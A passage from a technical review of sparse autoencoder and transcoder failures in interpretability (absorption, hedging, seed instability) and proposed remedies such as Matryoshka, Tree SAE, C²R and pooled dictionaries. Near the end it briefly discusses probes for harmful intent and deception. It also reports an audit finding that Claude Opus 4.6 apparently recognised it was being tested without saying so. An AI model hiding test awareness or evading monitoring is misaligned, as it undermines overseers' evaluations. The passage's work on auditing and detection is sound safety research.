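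Absorption can make a circuit graph unfaithful to the model even when the dictionary reconstructs the original activation perfectly. Olah argues that an SAE's latents only describe what an activation contains, so unusual choices of latent are forgivable if people can understand them. This no longer holds once the latents become nodes in a circuit. In the fully absorbed dictionary from Chanin and colleagues' proof, the latent for "short" reads only the word's own direction, $c$, but writes both $c$ and the "starts with S" direction, $p$. If a researcher removed $p$ from the activation, a model that relied on $p$ would lose the first letter. The latent, however, would stay fully on and continue to supply $p$, so with the error node held fixed, the graph would predict no change.

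Seed instability belongs partly to each group. Two SAEs that cover the same plane with different directions can both describe it accurately, so the only question left is which is simpler. Two transcoders for the same MLP also predict how its output changes with its input, and if their Jacobians differ, at most one can match the MLP's. Agreement between them wouldn't prove them right, because extra decoders incur little penalty in training whatever the seed, so every run could learn to skip the same step.

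## Training methods meant to prevent these distortions

Absorption and splitting can both lower the training loss, so training a standard SAE for longer is unlikely to remove them. Several groups have changed the loss or the architecture to discourage these distortions. Jacobian matching is one such change for transcoders, and the methods below are for SAEs. Seed instability needs other remedies, and the most promising so far combines several training runs.

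### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a dictionary that contains several smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation without help from the rest. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Apart from a term that keeps latents in use, the loss adds up the errors of these four dictionaries and the full one:

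$$L = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A BatchTopK rule controls the sparsity.

Suppose the parent latent, "starts with S", is in the smallest dictionary and the child latent, "short", is only in the largest. On "short", the activation is $p + c$, the parent's direction plus the word's own. If the parent latent fires, the smallest dictionary reconstructs $p$ and its squared error is 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the parent, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. Absorption still lets the full dictionary use one fewer active latent, but it increases the error of every smaller dictionary that lacks the "short" latent. But if the parent and child first appear in the same nested dictionary, no term in the loss discourages absorption between them.

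Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its general female-words latent still fired on them.

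In Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also reduced splitting, from about three latents per first letter to one. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues supports this result. Among seven designs with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and ReLU SAEs the most. The Matryoshka advantage was clearest at an L0 of 40 to 200. Above 200, these SAEs were often no better than the others across the benchmark's tests. Good reconstruction did not reliably predict low absorption. BatchTopK reconstructed activations best at low L0, and one design consistently had less absorption than another that reconstructed activations better.

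### Feature hedging

The smaller dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE mix correlated features together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that this happens when a dictionary has too few latents. They called it hedging because a latent that represents two features imperfectly can have a lower reconstruction error than one that represents a single feature perfectly.

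In one of their examples, a dictionary has only one latent. The parent feature occurs alone in 30% of activations and with its child in another 10%. If the latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's, tilted towards the child's, the average squared error is

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent pointing exactly along the parent has an error of 0.10. Tilting it 17° toward the child reduces the error to its minimum, about 0.07. If the parent is "starts with S" and the child is "short", the tilted latent would add 0.28 of "short" to the reconstruction of "sun". A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

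Hedging and absorption can affect the same pair of features, but they arise in different conditions:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss that favours it | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Latent for the child feature | Present | Missing |
| Effect on the parent latent | Encoder has a hole, decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder both include some of the child |
| Relationship between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
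| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | Wider | Narrower |

If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. With a second latent, the toy SAE recovered both features when they were correlated but neither implied the other. If one implied the other, adding a second latent would replace hedging with absorption.

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside a copy without the new latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because it leaves the parent latent's decoder direction unchanged.

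In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest SAE, with 65,536 latents, had some. In a separate test that added a single latent, the new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links among other things. The two latents are the kind of parent and child pair that the theory predicts.

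A Matryoshka SAE prevents absorption by training a small dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself, but this also causes hedging. The smallest dictionary used by Bussmann and colleagues had 2,048 latents, well within the range where Chanin and colleagues found severe hedging. A hedged "starts with S" latent would correctly fire on "short", but in a circuit for "sun" it could also have a spurious edge to any later latent that reads "short".

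Chanin and colleagues proposed giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the two cancel out at the right weight. In a toy model with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. When the children occurred with the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the parent latent still showed slight absorption for the rarest child and slight hedging for the most common one.

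They also trained SAEs with five nested levels on Gemma 2 2B, using ten seeds for each setting. When each level's weight was about three-quarters of the next larger level's, the SAEs did better than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on splitting and on two tests of how well latents isolate concepts, and absorption stayed low. On a third test of isolation, higher weights on the inner levels did better, and the researchers could not explain why. Because a language model's features differ widely in frequency, a single set of weights will probably leave some absorption and some hedging.

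### Explicit parents and children

In a Matryoshka SAE, nothing specifies which latent is the parent of which. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arranged the latents in layers and assigned each latent in the higher layers either to a parent in a lower layer or to a root that is always on. A child latent can fire only if its parent does:

$$z_{\text{child}}^* = \begin{cases} z_{\text{child}} & \text{if the parent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

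If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can't fire while its parent is inactive, so it can't completely absorb that parent. Partial absorption is still possible because the parent may be only weakly active. Each latent also has just one parent, but "short" is an adjective and a word about size as well as a word that starts with S. If the tree places it under "adjectives", it can still absorb "starts with S".

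The rule alone doesn't produce meaningful families either. One latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat". As a result, it was almost always active when another latent fired on those two words. Cao and colleagues therefore added a loss like the Matryoshka one, in which the first layer must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two layers together, and so on. This encourages the parent's direction to contribute to the child's concept. During training, they also moved unused child latents to parents that were active often or had large reconstruction errors.

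Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and less than standard TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both. The Matching Pursuit SAE, also designed to capture hierarchies, had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK SAEs. The Tree SAE's main drawback was that more of its latents never fired, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure. Some of its parent–child pairs were also unrelated in meaning.

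### Consistency across inputs

An L1 penalty sums the latents' values separately for each input. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2R* that this is the root cause of both absorption and splitting, because nothing encourages an SAE to represent a feature with the same latent on different inputs. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation (C²R), adds a penalty computed over a batch of inputs.

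Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s values across the batch, and let $j(i)$ be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent $i$. Their cosine similarity is $\rho_i$, or zero if it is negative. With $n$ latents, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2 \right)$$

The norm $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. Consider a batch in which the parent feature occurs alone on 90 inputs and with its child on 10, always at a strength of 1. The two penalties then favour opposite solutions:

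| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 110 | 104 |
| Sum of the two norms | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| Squared similarity, $\rho^2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Norms × squared similarity | 0 | 7.0 |

Jin and colleagues describe this as a theoretical guarantee against absorption, but it holds only under a condition. In the example, the sum of the norms falls until the child latent absorbs a quarter of the parent, and only then starts to rise. In a trained SAE, 88.1% of absorbing pairs met the condition. The similarity weight helps with the rest, since it increases as soon as the two directions begin to overlap. It may also push apart directions that do overlap in the model, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R could suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

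C²R was compared with three other methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each method used 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five seeds. One of them, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The output score in the table measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation, with 1 for a perfect match.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Average similarity to the nearest latent | Output score |
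|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK (standard) | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |

C²R removed about two-thirds of the absorption with no loss of output quality. Jin and colleagues write that it had the best absorption score in this test, but the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption in their own results. C²R's 95% confidence interval overlaps with OrtSAE's but not with the Matryoshka SAE's. The Matryoshka SAE also had less absorption than C²R on Llama 3 8B, at 0.035 compared with 0.041. C²R had the least absorption on Qwen3-8B, where even the standard SAE had a rate of only 0.007.

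The case for C²R is therefore that it adds little to training time, because Jin and colleagues compute the penalty only every fifth step, and that it avoids the narrow inner dictionaries that cause hedging. Jin and colleagues did not measure hedging, however. C²R and Matryoshka differ by only 0.003 in output score, so a researcher mainly worried about absorption has little reason to prefer C²R on these results.

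A dictionary needs more than low absorption. When Jin and colleagues removed the similarity weight, absorption fell slightly further, to 0.052, but the output score dropped to 0.844. Machine-written descriptions of that SAE's latents also predicted where they would fire more accurately than before, at 0.987 compared with 0.924. Someone choosing by absorption rate and labels would therefore have picked the version that was much worse at preserving the model's predictions.

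### Pooling latents from many runs

None of these methods is designed to produce the same latents from different seeds. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents recur across training runs. A related design seems to help. Gerasimov and colleagues tested an SAE that has to reconstruct activations at several sparsity levels at once. 2.8% of its latents were unstable, compared with 9.8% for an ordinary TopK SAE, though it explained slightly less variance (87.6% vs. 89.2%).

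Their own remedy uses the differences between runs. It has four steps:

1. Train several SAEs from different seeds and go through their decoder directions one at a time, adding each to a pool unless its similarity to one already there is 0.7 or more.
2. Estimate how often each direction in the pool reappears across the runs.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that reappear most often.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The original SAEs each had 1 billion.

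The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as the originals and had far fewer unstable latents, even with a modest number of source runs. An SAE built from the directions that reappeared least did worse than a randomly initialized one after the same brief training. On other benchmarks, the pooled SAE was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent, and its latents were easier to describe, but it was slightly worse at isolating concepts.

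The final training step also moved some latents towards directions that seldom reappear. This suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction, as expected from the earlier plane example, where a dictionary needs some set of directions to cover the plane.

Training the source dictionaries takes the most compute. This is manageable for a small SAE, but for a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B, Ameisen and colleagues' estimate implies that even four source runs would take more than 15,000 GPU hours.

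Ensembling, an earlier approach, combines whole SAEs instead of selecting latents from them. The simplest version joins the latents from all runs into one large dictionary, so a feature learned in every run appears several times. In a circuit, these copies would look like splitting. Another version trains each new SAE on what the previous ones did not reconstruct.

Archetypal SAEs need only one training run and tie each decoder direction to reference points derived from the training data. Their developers tested them on vision models, and shared starting weights may explain some of their stability. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on a language model's activations. The group also tried changing the reconstruction loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

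### Whether a stable dictionary is a correct one

ReLU SAEs were the most stable design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, but they had the most absorption in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the pattern fits the theory. An L1 penalty can give one solution a lower loss than the alternatives, which helps training reach it from every seed, and that solution can be the one with absorption.

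Pooling would not filter out an absorption that every run shares. It may even miss absorption that occurs in only some runs, because it compares only decoder directions, not encoders. Suppose the "starts with S" latent fires on "short" in one run but not in another. Both decoder directions point along $p$, so the two latents count as duplicates. The two runs' "short" latents also count as duplicates. In the simple example with equal strengths, one points along $c$ and the other along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives a similarity of 0.707, just above the cutoff. The pool keeps whichever latent came first.

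Gerasimov and colleagues did not report an absorption score for the pooled dictionary, so its effect on absorption is unknown. Pooling several Matryoshka SAEs might reduce both absorption and seed instability, but none of these papers tested it. Even then, every run could share the same hedging, because correlations in the training data don't depend on the seed.

### Untested in circuits

None of these papers tested whether rebuilding a circuit with an improved dictionary made it more complete. The closest evidence comes from a test adapted from Marks and colleagues. Researchers train a classifier on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always go together. They then set a few gender-related latents to zero and check whether the classifier can still identify the profession without relying on gender. Jin and colleagues reported scores of 0.035 for standard BatchTopK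 SAEs, 0.105 with C²R and 0.117 for Matryoshka SAEs.

These scores suggest that a researcher could remove a concept more cleanly by ablating a few latents, which matters for testing a circuit. They don't show whether the circuit would contain every latent that affects the answer, or whether it would look the same with another seed. All the experiments were on SAEs, so they provide no direct evidence about transcoder graphs.

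The improvement will probably be only partial, because absorption explained a minority of the misses that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied, and Matryoshka SAEs were not clearly better than other SAEs at keeping latents active when a prompt's wording changed slightly.

In the experiment on words beginning with E, the two main latents often weren't the most important ones for a particular word. A good place to start would be repeating that experiment with a Matryoshka SAE and a standard SAE of the same width and L0, to see how many of those failures disappear when absorption does. Training each SAE with several seeds would show whether the difference between them is larger than the variation between training runs.

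## What later steps can and cannot recover

Every other step in a circuit analysis comes after the dictionary. Steps that use only the latents' values cannot repair the dictionary's errors, but steps that go back to the dictionary's weights or the model's own activations can correct some of them, if the researcher knows what to look for.

### Two activations with the same latents

Let $z(x)$ be the list of latent values for an activation $x$. Suppose a different activation, $x'$, gives exactly the same list. A later step that sees only the latents computes some function $g$ of that list, and

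$$z(x) = z(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(z(x)) = g(z(x'))$$

whatever $g$ is. Better pruning, better labels or a more capable model reading the latents would only change $g$, so none of them could tell the two activations apart.

Pairs like this always exist when few latents are active. Moving an activation at right angles to the encoder rows of all the active latents leaves their values the same, and if the movement is small enough, no inactive latent switches on. In the SAE with the "short" latent, activations have 2,304 dimensions and about 59 latents are active per token, so an activation can move slightly in about 2,245 dimensions without changing any latent. Many of these movements may never occur on real text. The reconstruction error includes them, but only as an unlabeled vector.

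Absorption can give two different activations the same latent values. In the fully absorbed dictionary from Chanin and colleagues' proof, the "starts with S" latent is 0 and the "short" latent is 1 both on "short" ($p + c$) and on the same activation with the first-letter component $p$ removed ($c$).

### What survives in the decoder

The absorbed direction is still in the dictionary, because the "short" latent's decoder direction is $c + p$. Anyone who knows $p$ can add up how much of it the active latents write, where latent $i$ has value $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$:

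$$\sum_i a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

This sum fills the hole on "short", but a probe on the raw activation does better still:

| Activation | "Starts with S" present | Parent latent | Decoder sum | Probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun": $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "short": $p + c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "short" with $p$ removed: $c$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The decoder sum is wrong in the last row because it depends on the latents, which are the same as in the row above. The last row arises only after an intervention, so the sum may be good enough to describe what the model did on an ordinary prompt, but not to predict what would happen if someone changed the activation.

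Both repairs require knowing $p$. For first letters, a researcher can find $p$ by training a probe on a list of words. Without a probe, $c + p$ is one direction among thousands, with no indication that it is a sum. However, Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE recovered a "starts with E" component from the "Einstein" latent without being given that direction, but a meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary and can make the same kinds of error.

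The decoder sum also works only if the reconstruction contains the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. A feature without its own latent may still be part of other latents, in which case the decoder sum can find it. If the feature is present only in the reconstruction error, an analyst needs the raw activation to find it.

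### Grouping latents into supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues could group the three latents for "Digital" in the "DAG" graph because all three had positive edges to the same later latents. Those edges depend on the decoder weights, so they can reveal a property that a label based only on the text that activates a latent would miss. A researcher could also notice that the "short" latent feeds the same later latents as "starts with S" does on other prompts, and treat the two as one unit.

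Supernodes can therefore repair a clean split and some of the effects of absorption. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Grouping also makes it harder to tell whether a mechanism is general, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues expect a full solution to need dictionaries that represent concepts at several levels of detail.

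The labels can also be specific to one prompt. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Jordan includes a latent that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on his name. Including it may be correct for this prompt, but "Michael Jordan" would be a poor description of the latent elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues say their interpretations of latents are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when the latents fire.

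Grouping can't restore a latent that isn't in the graph, but Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive latent if they suspect it matters. They found some candidates by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looking at latents active on either prompt. The comparison showed that latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents.

Comparing "sun" with "short" would bring up the missing "starts with S" latent in the same way, but the result would be easy to misread. The latent's encoder row in the absorbed dictionary is $p - c$, so on "short" it receives +1 from the parent direction and −1 from the word's own direction. The graph would seem to show the model suppressing "starts with S" on "short", when the suppression exists only in the dictionary. The comparison would also fail if the dictionary had absorbed the feature on both words.

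### Labelling a graph automatically

An experienced researcher may need about two hours to read one attribution graph. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated the grouping. Their method starts from a finished graph, such as one for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five related test prompts, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records where each latent fires across these prompts and uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles:

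- detecting a particular word
- detecting a family of related words
- representing a relationship
- promoting a particular word as the next output.

Latents with the same role and name form a supernode. On the Dallas graph, the program grouped 458 of 1,182 latents into eight supernodes, whereas a public version labelled by hand has 21 latents in five supernodes. Latents in the automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from input to output, compared with 30% for those in the hand-labelled groups.

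Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the groups had the effects their names suggested. In prompts about the other 49 states, they suppressed the latents for each original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups for the Dallas graph. It never did with random latents from the same layers. Choosing the graph's most influential latents, whatever they represented, worked for only six states, even with about 100 latents at a time.

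The method also worked on three other kinds of factual question, though less consistently. It redirected 78% of answers about book authors (compared with 0% for random latents), 42% about company founders (8% for random latents) and 19% about painters (1% for random latents). The automatic labels therefore contain information about what the latents do.

But the method takes the latents as given. It names a word-detecting latent after the word it fires on most strongly, so it would call latent 1085 "short". The rules group only latents with the same name, so they would keep this one separate from "starts with S". Someone looking at the edges might connect the two, but the rules use only where a latent fires.

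A successful swap is also weak evidence that a group is complete. The amplification starts at 20 times a latent's original value, and the program searches for a better strength if that fails. At such strengths, a few of the relevant latents could change the answer even if the model normally relies on others too.

### Probes on raw activations

A linear probe bypasses the dictionary. In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary probes with probes built from SAE latents at detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets. Some test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. Others contained harmful text in a harmless request, such as to repeat the text in capital letters.

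On the new data, the ordinary linear probe had a 0.999 chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single latent could separate even the training prompts well. A probe with about 20 latents could, but by this measure it did distinctly worse on the new data than the ordinary probe. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. On prompts like those in training, it scored only 0.002 lower than the probe on the raw activation. On the new data it scored 0.048 lower, ranking about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the raw-activation probe. The reconstruction had apparently lost useful information or made it harder to read. Some of that information could still be in the latents, because the decoder combines them in a fixed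 way and a different classifier might use them better.

Marks (*Sparse Feature Circuits*) objected to using sparse-probe results to test how complete a dictionary is, because even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. People defined the category "harmful intent", and it need not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues also consider this possibility, but they still count the gap against SAEs because people need to detect harmful intent. Marks's objection applies less to the probe on the reconstruction, because that probe could use every dimension.

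This suggests that an auditor looking for deception should train a probe on examples of it before relying on a latent labelled "deceiving the user". Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. However, a probe may fail if the deception that matters looks different from the training examples.

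A probe can find information in a model's activations but can't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the presence of information alone. For "short", the evidence that the model uses the information came from Chanin and colleagues' ablation of latent 1085.

Researchers can also trace a graph back from a probe. If they did this for the "starts with S" probe on the word "short", as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* does for other concepts, the graph should show the "short" latent as a major source of the feature, whatever the latent's label.

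Latents are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. While examining latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless training data contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They fixed this before running the comparison, and the fix also helped the ordinary probes. Dictionaries aren't the only way to find such problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simpler methods.

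### What intervention tests confirm

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs' predictions on 20 prompts. They ablated every latent in each graph and measured how much each later latent changed. They ranked the pairs of latents twice, once by how strongly the graph connected them, counting indirect paths, and once by the size of the measured effect. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two orders are identical. Few pairs had a strong predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse.

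The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which latents affect which others, but some of their agreement with interventions comes from the method itself. A direct edge is calculated from the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder row. The intervention changes the activation along that same decoder direction and holds attention patterns fixed, as the graph does. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" by these interventions.

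Indirect effects are a better test of the graph than direct effects. Suppose the graph has an edge from latent A to latent B and another from B to latent C. Suppressing A will almost automatically reduce B, but C will fall as predicted only if the model passes the change on in the way the graph describes. Ameisen and colleagues did not report the 0.72 correlation separately for direct and indirect connections.

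In a broader test of how well the local replacement model predicts the original model's behavior, researchers made the same changes in both and compared the effects on later activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The tests of particular circuits were less strict. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect their interventions only partly capture the relevant mechanisms.

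Several kinds of dictionary error could pass an ablation test:

| Error | Result of ablating latents in the graph | A test that could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent is silent on "short" | The latent isn't in the graph, and its value is already zero | Remove the probe direction from the raw activation |
| "Short" latent's label leaves out the first letter | Ablation has a large effect, as the graph predicts | Remove only the part of the latent along the probe direction |
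| Pruning removes a latent that matters for one word | Nobody tests the latent | Ablate latents separately for each word |
| Cross-layer transcoder skips a step | The graph has no latent for the missing step | Cut the connection between layers in the model |

A dictionary with absorbed features could therefore score perfectly on an ablation test and still lead to the wrong explanation. The tests in the right-hand column work because they check the model again, but the researcher has to suspect a particular error before using each one.

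### Circuits made of neurons

Another option is to trace circuits through the model's own neurons, which avoids training a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the subject–verb agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each version of the task and tested the circuits on 40 more.

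A circuit of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on two tests. The first held every neuron outside the circuit at its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. The second held the circuit's neurons at their averages instead and checked whether the preference disappeared.

This looks very different from Marks and colleagues' result, in which about 1,500 neurons explained only half of a smaller model's performance. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two changes. Earlier comparisons used an MLP's outputs, which are mixtures of the values inside it. Arora and colleagues used the values inside the MLP instead, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect more accurately, which closed the remaining gap with SAE latents.

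Neurons don't depend on a dictionary's seed or width, and the full set determines the MLP's output exactly, so there is no reconstruction error. They can also represent intermediate steps. On questions like the one about Dallas, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

The method shares two problems with circuits built from dictionaries. It freezes attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why information moves between tokens. It also selects neurons by their average effect over many sentences, so it could leave out a neuron that matters for only one word, as happened with latents in the "starts with E" experiment. In addition, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which was the original reason for training dictionaries.

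Researchers disagree about how serious this last problem is. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the most famous examples and that people can now understand most neurons in large models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter much on any one token, but not that each has a simple meaning.

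Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons, even after they set weak neuron activations to zero. Their tests covered varied text and included measures of how well people or models could interpret the units. Arora and colleagues mainly compared how few units could account for a grammar task. Neurons could easily do well on that comparison and worse on Ameisen and colleagues' tests.

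In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. So neurons seem to be a useful starting point when no labels are available.

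### Anthropic's change of priorities

The Anthropic team that developed attribution graphs has moved away from trying to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December 2026 that this had been the team's main goal, but that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

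One reason Lindsey gives is that safety work needs interpretability now. Models can now solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. The team also needs to investigate cases where models have behaved badly. The change is therefore good evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect complete accounts soon enough to meet its current safety needs, but weaker evidence that better dictionaries could never provide them.

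Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar decision, one more closely tied to the faults of dictionaries. In March 2025, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority, and Smith and colleagues gave absorption as one reason for their pessimism about SAEs. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging improvement. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems.

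*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer Anthropic method that starts from raw activations but doesn't require the researcher to choose a concept first. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so.

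This could help an auditor find deception without a latent for "deceiving the user" or a probe trained on examples of it. But the descriptions have a similar limit to latents. If two activations produce the same description, someone reading only the text can't tell them apart. Training also rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.
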